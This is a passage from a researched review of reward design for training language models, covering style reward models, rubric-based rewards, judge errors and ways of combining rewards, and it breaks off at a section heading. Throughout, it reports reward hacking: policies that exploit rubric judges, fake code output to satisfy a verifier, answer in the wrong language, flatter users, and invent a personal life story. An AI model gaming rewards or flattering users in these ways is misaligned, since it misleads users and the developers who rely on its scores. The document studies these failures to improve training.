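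The training examples needed known right answers, so authorship determined the labels. A matching text was either something else by the same author or a piece with up to six words swapped for synonyms. A mismatched text came from another author or from a language model, whose output was either off topic or an imitation of the style. The training set had about 17,200 pairs from 63 authors of news articles, emails and essays.

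After supervised fine-tuning on written analyses, the reward model was trained with a form of RLVR. It received +1 for scoring the matching text higher, 0 for getting the order wrong and −1 for breaking the output format. A checkable reward can therefore train a model to judge style, even though the reward can't measure a reply's style directly.

The 7-billion-parameter version picked the right text 93.8% of the time for news articles and 94.6% for other writing, all by authors who were not in the training set. It scored 92.3% on kinds of writing it had not seen in training, such as blogs and chat logs. The model it started from scored between 72.4% and 77.6% on these tests, and three ordinary reward models scored between 62.8% and 69.2%. Without special training, Llama-3.1-70B did as well as the new model, but it is ten times the size.

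Some of these comparisons may have been easy. If the researchers built the test pairs the same way as the training pairs, some would set a lightly edited text against an off-topic one. The main tests also used only five authors, and the test on new kinds of writing used only three.

A developer could give such a reward model a page of a ship's cook talking and use it to reward the tutor for sounding like him. This would measure persona much more closely than counting the word "galley". The model would be a poorer guide to what a pupil wants, because the labels record who wrote a text, not what anyone preferred to read. An anxious pupil who writes in terse fragments probably doesn't want a tutor who does the same. High accuracy on human writing also doesn't show that the scores would stay accurate once a policy was trained to raise them.

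### Learning a reward from expert writing

Other researchers at Meta have tried to get a writing reward from texts that experts have published, without collecting preferences. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, removed a section from a good research paper, had a leading model write a replacement of similar length, and asked an LLM judge whether the original or the replacement was better. The judge preferred the model's section 63.5% to 84.6% of the time, depending on which models wrote and judged. When the judge used a rubric written by a language model, the model's section always won.

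Li and colleagues treat these verdicts as errors because they assume the published section is better, which seems reasonable for carefully chosen papers. If they are right, a reward model trained on an LLM's choices, as DeepSeek's was, could make a policy write more like a language model.

To correct the judge, they revised the instructions for writing its rubrics. They showed an optimizer model the current instructions and the cases where the human section had lost, and asked it for changes that would raise the human section's score relative to the model's. At first, human sections averaged 3.4 and the model's averaged 7.6. After several revisions, human sections averaged 5.0 and the model's 2.7 on papers that the optimizer had not seen. The early rubrics had listed everything in the paper that a section might mention, which favoured sections that tried to summarize the whole paper, while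 the later ones favoured sections that were selective and concise.

This method could learn to spot a language model's verbal habits without learning to judge quality. The researchers asked the optimizer to avoid superficial signs. In their tests, well-written human papers outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points and badly written ones by only 0.37, so the rubrics seem to measure quality to some extent.

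They then trained Qwen3.5-27B against the learned rubrics with GRPO. In the table, expert human writing scores 10.

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of research papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Continuing a story | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Sections of Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

In small blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model to the original by 16 to 2 on their own papers and by 19 to 1 on stories. They had built the system, but the results at least show that human readers could see the gains. Li and colleagues attribute the small gain on Wikipedia articles partly to the judge used in training. Judge quality also mattered more generally. When Qwen3.5-27B itself was the judge, it scored model writing above human writing on stories and Wikipedia articles, even with the improved rubrics.

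The scores from training on research papers are unusually clear evidence of reward hacking. After one round, the model scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, higher than the human experts. Its score on a second set of rubrics, written to expose its remaining weaknesses, fell from 10.4 to 7.0. Another round of training that included the second set brought that score back to 10.4. A learned reward may need to be replaced regularly, just as Beam's developers had to keep collecting new human ratings.

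The rubrics did not capture some changes. In stories, the average sentence grew from 13.4 words to 27.1, while the human writers averaged 17.1. The researchers added a program that counts such features and rewards similarity to the human text. The average then fell to 19.7 words with no loss in the rubric score. A simple count worked well because it only had to correct a measurable drift, and the learned reward still covered the rest.

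For tutoring, the same approach would start from transcripts of excellent human tutors. The transcripts would help adaptability most if they included different kinds of pupils, so that the learned criteria could depend on the pupil.

### When users reward agreement

Preference rewards can also cause problems when they accurately measure what people like in the moment. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

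On May 2, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, automatic evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update.

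A thumbs-up records a user's reaction to one reply, usually before the user knows whether the advice was good. A pupil might give one to a tutor that praises a wrong answer, and discover the mistake only in the exam. OpenAI's explanation is a judgement about several changes made at once and isn't based on a controlled experiment, so it can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the new reward.

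### Warmth and accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) isolated a related drawback in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They had the chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version on questions with known answers.

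The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models on all four sets of questions. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general trivia, with an average of 7.4. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but every average increase was smaller on questions without these additions.

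The researchers ruled out several other explanations. Two models trained on the same conversations in a cold, concise style were about as accurate as the originals or better, so fine-tuning alone didn't cause the errors. Warm replies were shorter on average, but an effect of 7.0 points remained after adjusting for length. Instructing a model to be warm also increased errors, though the effect was smaller and less consistent than that of training.

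The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary of the later version in *Nature*, includes an example about the myth that coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models correctly dismiss the myth, but a warm model called coughing "an interesting response" and discussed it as though it might help. Announcing the *Nature* version of their paper, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) put the loss of accuracy at "up to 30%" and say that warm models were 40% more likely to validate false beliefs. The published title is more cautious than the preprint's because it uses "can reduce accuracy".

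Ibrahim and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so their study doesn't show what happens when a reward for warmth competes with a reward for correctness. RLVER, which used a simulated user's feelings as the reward, lowered its model's MATH500 score by only about 1 point. The two results are compatible, because Ibrahim and colleagues also found little or no change on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Warmth seems to do most harm where a correct answer might disappoint or contradict the user, which the answer to a maths problem rarely does.

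These results also allow a realistic estimate of the style filter's effect. If neutral answers are right 80% of the time and warm ones 7.4 percentage points less often, the ideal correctness reward would lower the share of warm answers only from 60% to about 58%. On arithmetic, where warm models were about as accurate, it would hardly change the share at all. An ideal correctness reward would therefore do little to reduce a tutor's warmth on maths problems. The greater risk is that a reward for warmth could lead the tutor to agree with a sad pupil who is sure that 3/4 + 1/6 is 4/10.

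## Grading against rubrics

A reward model combines correctness, warmth and layout into one score without anyone choosing how much each counts. With a rubric, developers list the criteria for a good response and weight them explicitly, and an LLM judge checks the response against the list. For example, "gives 11/12 as the answer" and "responds to the pupil's nerves" can be separate items. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned such lists into a reward for GRPO.

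### From a prompt to a reward

Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions with reference answers. For each question, they gave o3-mini or GPT-4o the reference answer and had it write an average of about 7.5 grading criteria. Each criterion has to make sense on its own, so a judge without expert knowledge can check it. The model also labels each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake to avoid).

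One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The formula in the reference answer gives 780 milliequivalents for a full correction, but the recommended dose is about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast can cause complications. The rubric has two essential criteria, the formula and the dose of 150. Three important criteria cover the reason for a partial dose, the steps of the calculation and the patient's details. The rubric also has one optional criterion and one pitfall.

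The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the response meets:

reward = Σ w·c / Σ w

where c is 1 if the judge decides that the response meets the criterion and 0 if not, and w is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.8 for pitfalls. They word a pitfall as something the response avoids, so avoiding it earns the points. A rubric with a single criterion, whether the answer matches the reference, is the accuracy reward of RLVR.

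With these weights, the bicarbonate rubric adds up to 5.2. A response that used the formula and the patient's details correctly but recommended all 780 would still earn at least 1.7/5.2, or 0.33. A verifier that checked only the dose would give it 0.

Gunjal and colleagues call this sum explicit aggregation. In their alternative, implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response one rating from 1 to 10, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. The judge can then treat a dangerous dose as decisive, but the developer can no longer see how much each criterion counted.

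### A rubric for the nervous pupil

The table grades the four answers to the pupil who asked for 3/4 + 1/6 using the same method. It applies one possible rubric, with the weights above and explicit aggregation.

| Criterion | Weight | A: correct and warm | B: correct and curt | C: correct, out of persona | D: warm but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 11/12 as the answer | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
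| Explains why the fractions need a common denominator | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Responds to the pupil's nerves | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Talks like a ship's cook | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Doesn't bury the working in praise | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| **Advantage** | | +1.59 | −1.04 | +0.05 | −0.60 |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward gave A, B and C the same advantage. With the rubric, A gets by far the strongest reinforcement, and C gets almost none because it dropped the persona. But D scores higher than B, so training would discourage the curt, correct answer more than the kind but wrong one. Giving the right answer a weight above 1.4 would put B above D.

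Each prompt has its own rubric, so the criteria can also change with the pupil. For the advanced pupil in a hurry, an item for reaching the key trick within two sentences could replace the one about nerves. As with a reward model, this only works if the prompt gives some sign of who is asking.

Adding up points also loses information. A reply that ignores the pupil's nerves and a reply that drops the cook's voice each lose 0.7, so they earn the same reward. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) add in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that fixed points don't reflect how well a criterion separates the responses being compared. In the table, all four responses pass the item about praise, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

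Yazdani and colleagues instead treat the criteria like questions in an exam. In the standard model of this kind, a response of quality θ meets a criterion with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the criterion's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. Their method predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and criterion, then estimates quality from the whole pattern of verdicts. It assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality. This is more plausible for a medical checklist than for a tutor's rubric, since a curt reply can be right and a warm one wrong.

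### Results on medical and scientific questions

Gunjal and colleagues used the method to train Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested medical training on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, and science training on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The rubrics in the last two rows came from GPT-4o.

| Reward | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond |
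|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.2 | 30.3 |
| Judge's rating alone | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Judge's rating, comparing with the reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| One generic rubric for every prompt | 24.7 | 34.9 |
| A rubric for each prompt, explicit | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| A rubric for each prompt, implicit | 31.9 | 36.6 |

On HealthBench, the best rubric reward beat the judge's unaided rating by 7 points, a relative gain of 28%, but beat the rating based on the reference answer by only 0.4 points. The rubrics came from the same reference answers, so much of their value may come from the expert information in those answers rather than from the checklist. Rubrics still have a practical advantage, because developers can read and edit them.

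The science results are less clear. The model trained with explicit aggregation did no better than the untrained one, and scores varied by up to 5 points between repeated tests of the same model. Implicit aggregation did better than explicit aggregation on both benchmarks. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the judge can balance the criteria for each prompt better than fixed weights can.

In a further experiment on HealthBench's own questions, a generic rubric led to a score of 29.0, and rubrics written for each prompt led to 37.2. Removing the weights or the pitfalls from the rubrics made little difference. Gunjal and colleagues think the pitfalls did little because language models have trouble predicting which mistakes another model will make. Access to reference answers mattered more. Rubrics led to a score of 35.9 when o3-mini wrote them with reference answers, and 32.4 when it wrote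 them without.

Good rubrics seem harder to get than good judges. *RubricBench* (2026) tests how accurately judges assess responses. In that test, Qwen3.5-Plus was right 56.9% of the time without a rubric, 59.3% with a rubric written by a language model, and 84.2% with one written by people.

### Rubrics for style and character

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) wrote rubrics for tone. They assembled more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, language models, or both together, then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 5,000 samples to produce a model called Rubicon-preview.

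Their empathy rubric covers how authentic the response's persona is and how well the response addresses the user's emotional state. Another, Plain Narrative, describes a voice with short sentences, concrete detail and restrained emotion. The judge scores each of this rubric's three main criteria from 1 to 5 and counts any hint of artificiality as a serious failure.

Rubicon-preview's average score on seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following rose from 65.3 to 70.5, the 5.2-point gain that the paper highlights. The largest increase was 13.0 points on Judgemark, which tests how well a model judges writing rather than how well it writes. Without Judgemark, the average gain is 3.9 points. The emotional intelligence score rose from 73.4 to 79.6, and the creative writing score rose from 77.8 to 81.9.

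A sample reply gives more reason to doubt the style. The models were asked when they had felt most alive. The original model replied that it doesn't have personal experiences and asked about the user's. Rubicon-preview described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, during which its body was "a symphony of ache". This is more vivid but neither true nor plain. A rubric for an authentic voice can reward a made-up life story unless another criterion forbids it. Such a story would be harmless if the model were playing a ship's cook and the user knew the cook was a character.

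Huang and colleagues also ran into reward hacking in early runs, when the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. They looked for patterns in responses with unusually high rewards, then wrote a check for opening praise of the user's question ("This is a great question") and for praise of the response itself. A response containing either now gets a reward of 0, whatever its other merits. They report that this veto allowed longer and more stable training. The rule is narrow enough that "You're doing great" passes, because it praises the pupil.

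A veto on wrong answers would also fix the tutor's rubric. If D's reward were 0, the advantages would become +1.31 for A, −0.26 for B, +0.39 for C and −1.44 for D.

Style training did not clearly conflict with reasoning. Rubicon-preview's average on five reasoning benchmarks went from 73.8 to 73.4. It gained 4.2 points on the 2024 AIME, which Huang and colleagues emphasise, but that is little more than one problem out of 30. It lost 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 4.3 on LiveCodeBench. They did find a conflict between creativity and strict instruction following, which they call the seesaw effect. Training only on creativity and empathy rubrics lowered the IFEval score by 5.9 points, while training only on instruction-following rubrics lowered the emotional intelligence score by 2.2. They therefore trained on instructions first and creative tasks second. They leave open how the effect would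 play out alongside RLVR.

Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model with both verifiable rewards and a self-critique rubric reward, in which the model learns from evaluating its own outputs (*Kimi K2*, 2025). Kimi's announcement gives competition coding as an example of a verifiable task and writing a research report as one that is usually not verifiable. Using the model as its own judge removes the need for a separate one, but the model may miss the kinds of faults it tends to produce.

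Other developers appear to be doing something similar. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites 2026 technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that rubric-guided rewards are useful in large-scale training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) lists style, consistency and length as things to reward besides correctness, citing reports from Microsoft AI and Xiaomi. Neither paper details how much those developers rewarded tone.

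*Behavior Rewards*, an entry in an online glossary, describes the general practice, in which developers write a specification of the behaviour they want and a judge scores how closely each transcript matches it. The entry warns that training can easily overshoot the desired behaviour, so a reward for politeness can produce "groveling filler".

### Adding criteria gradually

A policy can also learn to exploit a fixed rubric. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction against a fixed rubric. The reward rose almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its original version on new prompts did not consistently improve. When they trained on one criterion at a time, such as character development, performance on that criterion kept improving while overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined.

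Their method, RcRL, therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps. It also replaces scores with comparisons. The model writes eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the starting model compares them in pairs on one criterion at a time. For each criterion,

reward = comparisons won / 7

The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half. With three criteria, the weights are ½, ¼ and ¼. The design relies on good writing being easier to recognise than to produce. Motwani and colleagues checked this by having the model choose the best of several of its own stories, and its choices beat a single attempt more than half the time.

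The table shows how often each trained model beat the original on FictionBench, a creative-writing test with GPT-5.2 as judge.

| Training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole rubric from the start, scores | 57.5 |
| Whole rubric from the start, comparisons | 69.6 |
| Criteria added gradually, scores | 55.7 |
| Criteria added gradually, comparisons | 73.9 |

Most of the improvement in fiction came from the comparisons. On HealthBench, the gradual rubric mattered more. When the judge gave scores, the gradual rubric raised the improvement over the original model from 8.3% to 13.4%, and switching to comparisons added only 1.2 points. Motwani and colleagues explain that a judge can reliably score a medical criterion, such as whether a response lists all the side effects, but has more trouble scoring a subjective one. Criteria for tone are probably more like those for fiction, so a tutor's warmth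 may also be easier to judge by comparison.

Three professional annotators preferred RcRL's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, so the gain isn't limited to LLM judges' ratings. The order of the criteria mattered little on FictionBench, where three random orders gave win rates of 73.9% to 81.0%. Adding a KL penalty reduced the win rate to 50.5%, about even with the original model.

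RcRL needs many judgements. Eight stories make 28 pairs, so judging every pair on 13 criteria takes 364 comparisons for each prompt. On HealthBench, though, RcRL's single list of 13 criteria brought an improvement of 14.6%, slightly more than the 13.5% from prompt-specific rubrics. That seems to contradict Gunjal and colleagues' poor results with a generic rubric. The results may differ because Motwani and colleagues based their list on HealthBench's own rubrics and also changed the training method.

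### Errors by the judge and gaps in the rubric

A policy can exploit a judge that misapplies the criteria, or criteria that leave out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the judges' verdicts.

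Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly started to credit and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members rejected / weight of all new credits

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

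By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the apparent new progress was false. On HealthBench, the medical model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, was also the judge in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, so a better judge might have improved their results.

The false credits fell into three groups. In 36.0% of cases, a criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the response only implied or left out. In 29.4%, the response covered a related idea or the general topic but not the specific point. A criterion such as "responds to the pupil's nerves and explains the common denominator" would be prone to the first kind of error, so it is safer to split it in two, as in the tutor's rubric.

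Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell, without the expensive panel, when to stop training. They show the policy the rubric, have it write a response, and compare how probable that response is with and without the rubric in the prompt. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to do unprompted what the rubric requires. In all four runs, the difference tracked the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking at about the time real progress ended.

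Using a better judge did not stop responses from getting worse in ways the rubrics missed. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, a panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it compared the responses without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

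The rubrics' weighting likely explains why the trained model's responses grew longer and contained more false claims. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. The trained model met more of the first kind and slightly fewer of the second. Listing facts that should appear is easier than listing every way a response can be bloated or misleading. The evidence is only correlational, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing the weights would help, and they ran each set-up only once.

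HealthBench's own rubrics are similarly one-sided, with 76.1% of their weight on things to include. Overall quality may therefore also have fallen in the other studies despite higher HealthBench scores. A tutor's rubric would have the same weakness if it gave points for reassurance, food metaphors and encouragement but took none away for excess, because the policy could earn full marks even if it surrounded a two-line sum with a page of nautical talk.

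Weng and colleagues try to fill this gap by combining the rubric score with a rating of the whole response and programmed checks for requirements such as length. With this reward, Qwen3-4B's creative-writing score rose from 59.4 to 79.8 and its IFEval score from 83.4 to 86.5. The overall rating can lower the reward for a reply that meets every criterion but reads badly, but it brings back some of the vagueness that rubrics were meant to remove.

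### How much judge error matters

A good judge can be expensive because it has to grade every response during training. Plesner and colleagues therefore compared judges for training models on medical, legal and financial tasks. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and graded the results with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

Gemma 4 26B, a small open-weight model, was almost as good a training judge as any that Plesner and colleagues tried. On average, models trained with it scored 1 point below those trained with the best judge for each test and achieved 95% of the possible improvement. Grading 1,000 tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. The team chose Gemma after seeing the results, so the comparison somewhat favors it. An even cheaper option, chosen mainly by price, was 2.7 points behind on average and achieved only 46% of the possible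 improvement on one of the medical tests.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on long sums with decimals and added errors to a perfect verifier. Random errors slowed learning but hardly affected the final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format had the same effect, because the model learned to avoid that format.

Systematically accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted any answer close to the right one, accuracy stopped improving early. When it accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin with that word, and accuracy again stopped improving early. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero because the model learned to write imitation Python code and make up its output instead of doing the arithmetic.

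Random errors are less harmful, as a short calculation shows. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a fraction f of the responses that fail a criterion and wrongly rejects a fraction m of those that meet it. The average reward is then 1 − m for meeting the criterion and f for failing it, so meeting it is rewarded more as long as f + m is less than 1. With f = 0.3 and m = 0.1, the averages are 0.9 and 0.3, so the training signal is weaker than it would be without errors but still favors meeting the criterion.

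Suppose the judge accepts any reply that contains "don't worry" as a response to the pupil's nerves. If only 2% of hollow replies contain the phrase before training, the judge will wrongly accept only 2% of them in a test at that point. Once the policy has learned to include the phrase every time, the judge will accept all of them, and the criterion will no longer reward kind replies more than hollow ones.

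The two studies are therefore compatible. A judge's average error rate matters less than whether the policy can learn a behaviour that triggers the errors, and whether it learns that behaviour instead of the real skill. Plesner and colleagues' results support this. On difficult medical tasks, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference judges about equally well, both with an F1 score (which combines false acceptances and false rejections) of about 0.76. Training an 8-billion-parameter model with Gemma as the judge gave one of the best results. Training it with Qwen3 8B, which in effect made the model its own judge, left it worse than before.

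Cheap judges are also not necessarily weak, and many of those in the study agreed well with the reference judges. But the reference judges used the same rubrics as the training judges, so the study could not detect the kind of failure that Mahmoud and colleagues found by removing the rubrics.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such errors, also concludes that harm depends on whether the policy can discover the judge's mistakes. Rubric judges err mostly by accepting too much, which is more dangerous than rejecting too much. In one experiment it describes, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies found six after 68 to 478 steps and never found the other two. A short trial run could therefore miss a flaw that a full run would expose.

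*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, self-praise and verbosity as typical exploits of rubric judges. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a test for exploits that appear only during training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses to unfamiliar prompts, and a widening gap between their scores indicates hacking. A constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter.

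Even this test can fail. In *Checking the Checkers*, policies trained with reasoning models as judges produced outputs that also fooled the stronger judge used to evaluate them. These policies reached a win rate of 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. For a quality such as warmth, people therefore need to read some of the replies as well.

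## Combining correctness with other rewards

Developers who score tone with a rubric judge or a reward model still have to combine that score with the one for correctness. The formula they choose determines how far a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other.

### Three totals for the same four answers

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward gave the four answers to the nervous pupil 2, 2, 2 and 1 points. Suppose a judge also gives them tone scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1. Developers could add the tone scores to the reward, add them only when the answer is correct (a gate), or normalize the two rewards separately within the group before adding them.

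| Response | Sum | Advantage | Gated sum | Advantage | Advantage, normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and warm | 3 | +1.73 | 3 | +1.41 | +1.58 |
| B: correct and curt | 2 | −0.58 | 2 | 0 | −0.42 |
| C: correct, out of persona | 2 | −0.58 | 2 | 0 | −0.42 |
| D: warm but wrong | 2 | −0.58 | 1 | −1.41 | −0.73 |

In the last column, the accuracy scores become +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73, and the tone scores become +1, −1, −1 and +1. The format scores again contribute nothing. B and C tie throughout because none of the scores measures persona.

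A plain sum gives a point of tone the same value as a point of accuracy, so D's kindness cancels out its wrong answer, and training discourages the curt correct answer exactly as much as the kind wrong one. Doubling the weight on accuracy would fix this. The totals would then be 4, 3, 3 and 2, and the advantages would be the same as with the gate.

The gate treats tone as worthless unless the answer is correct. It differs from the doubled weight only in how it ranks wrong answers. The doubled weight still scores a kind wrong answer above a cold wrong one, so the tutor can learn some kindness even from problems it can't solve. The gate gives both the same score, so the tutor learns nothing about tone from a group in which every sampled answer is wrong.

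Separate normalization lets the group set the exchange rate. If a fraction p of the responses earn a yes-or-no reward, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so each point is worth

1 / √(p(1 − p))

That is 2 when half of the group earns the point and 2.31 when three quarters do. D ranks below B only because accuracy split this group less evenly than tone did. If a harder problem produces two correct curt answers, a wrong curt one and a wrong warm one, their advantages are +0.42, +0.42, −1.58 and +0.73, so training reinforces the wrong warm answer most. Separate normalization keeps one reward from dominating another, but it doesn't give correctness priority.

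### Differences that disappear in a sum

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that normalizing the sum of several rewards can erase differences between responses. Suppose a group has two responses, each scored on two yes-or-no rewards. If the totals are 0 and 1 in one group and 0 and 2 in another, GRPO gives both groups advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. (These values use the sample standard deviation; the version in the tutor example would give −1 and +1.) The response that earned both rewards therefore gets no more reinforcement than the response that earned only one.

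GDPO, their alternative, normalizes each reward within the group and then adds the results. The advantages are still ±0.71 in the group where one reward differs, but ±1.41 in the group where both differ. GDPO then rescales the advantages over the whole training batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

GDPO can't separate every tie. When three responses each total one point, two of them earning it from one reward and the third from the other, the two rewards are exact opposites within the group. With equal weights, their normalized scores cancel, so all three advantages are zero. Liu and colleagues give this example but say that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages.

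GDPO's advantages also reflect a developer's weights more closely. Suppose all four of the tutor's answers are correct, two are warm, and tone has a weight of 0.1. GRPO would still give the warm answers an advantage of +1 and the others −1, as with CALIF's small bonus. GDPO applies the weight after normalizing, so the advantages are +0.1 and −0.1 before the batch step, and a minor preference about tone has only a small effect on easy problems.

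Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool use, maths and programming, but not on tone. In the tool-use test, a model has to call the right functions in the required format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. They also tried GRPO without its division by the standard deviation, a change that does distinguish the two groups above. With that version, accuracy was 29.3% and the model never learned the format.

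Later comparisons found smaller benefits. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained programming models of four sizes with seven rewards. On average over four benchmarks, GDPO was within 0.2 points of GRPO at three sizes and 1.6 points ahead at the largest, 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method did better than either, with 51.5% at that size compared with GRPO's 47.3%. It keeps GRPO's summed reward and changes only what the algorithm divides by, so that rewards on a large scale don't dominate the denominator. For the tutor, this would give advantages of +0.82 for A and −0.27 for the other three. The method changes the size of the update, but D still ties with B, because dividing all the advantages in a group by the same number can't change their order.

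### Rewards on different scales

In the tutor example, both scores run from 0 to 1. If the judge scored tone from 0 to 10 instead, tone would overwhelm correctness. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how strongly. When rewards are unrelated to one another and the group is large, the correlation between one reward and GRPO's advantage is

standard deviation of that reward / standard deviation of the total

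If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The total's correlation is 0.20 with the first reward and 0.98 with the second, so the first would have little effect on training. MO-GRPO normalizes each reward separately before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71. GDPO later did the same, then also normalized the total across the batch.

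In their main experiment, which is unusually relevant to style, they trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by not writing in Japanese. One of its outputs was a simple English paraphrase, which received a readability score of 0.99.

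| Llama, English to Japanese | Accuracy score | Readability score | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The last column shows scores from an LLM judge, which neither method used in training. By those scores, the readability reward made the translations worse when GRPO simply added it to the rest of the reward.

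Fixing the reward worked nearly as well as changing the algorithm. When translating into Chinese, the GRPO model produced outputs that were not in Chinese 68.7% of the time, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues then added a large penalty for answering in the wrong language. GRPO's rate fell to 1.2%, and the judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's 71.5% of the time, up from 33.2%. With the same penalty, the judge preferred MO-GRPO's translations 74.0% of the time. MO-GRPO's normalization had limited the damage from a flaw in the reward, so fixing that flaw removed most of its lead over GRPO.

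Normalizing group by group may not be necessary. When the researchers measured each reward's mean and spread once, on older translation data, and used those fixed values throughout training, the results were close to MO-GRPO's and there was no reward hacking. They warn that the mean and spread vary between kinds of text, which can make training unstable.

Giving two rewards equal influence can also keep a model from improving much on either. In a test on general requests, one reward came from a reward model that tends to prefer long answers, and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. MO-GRPO barely changed a Qwen model's scores, which went from 5.55 to 5.51 for preference and from 0.42 to 0.44 for length. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when both rewards matter, but a tutor trained to be both reassuring and brief might likewise learn neither.

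### Gates and penalties

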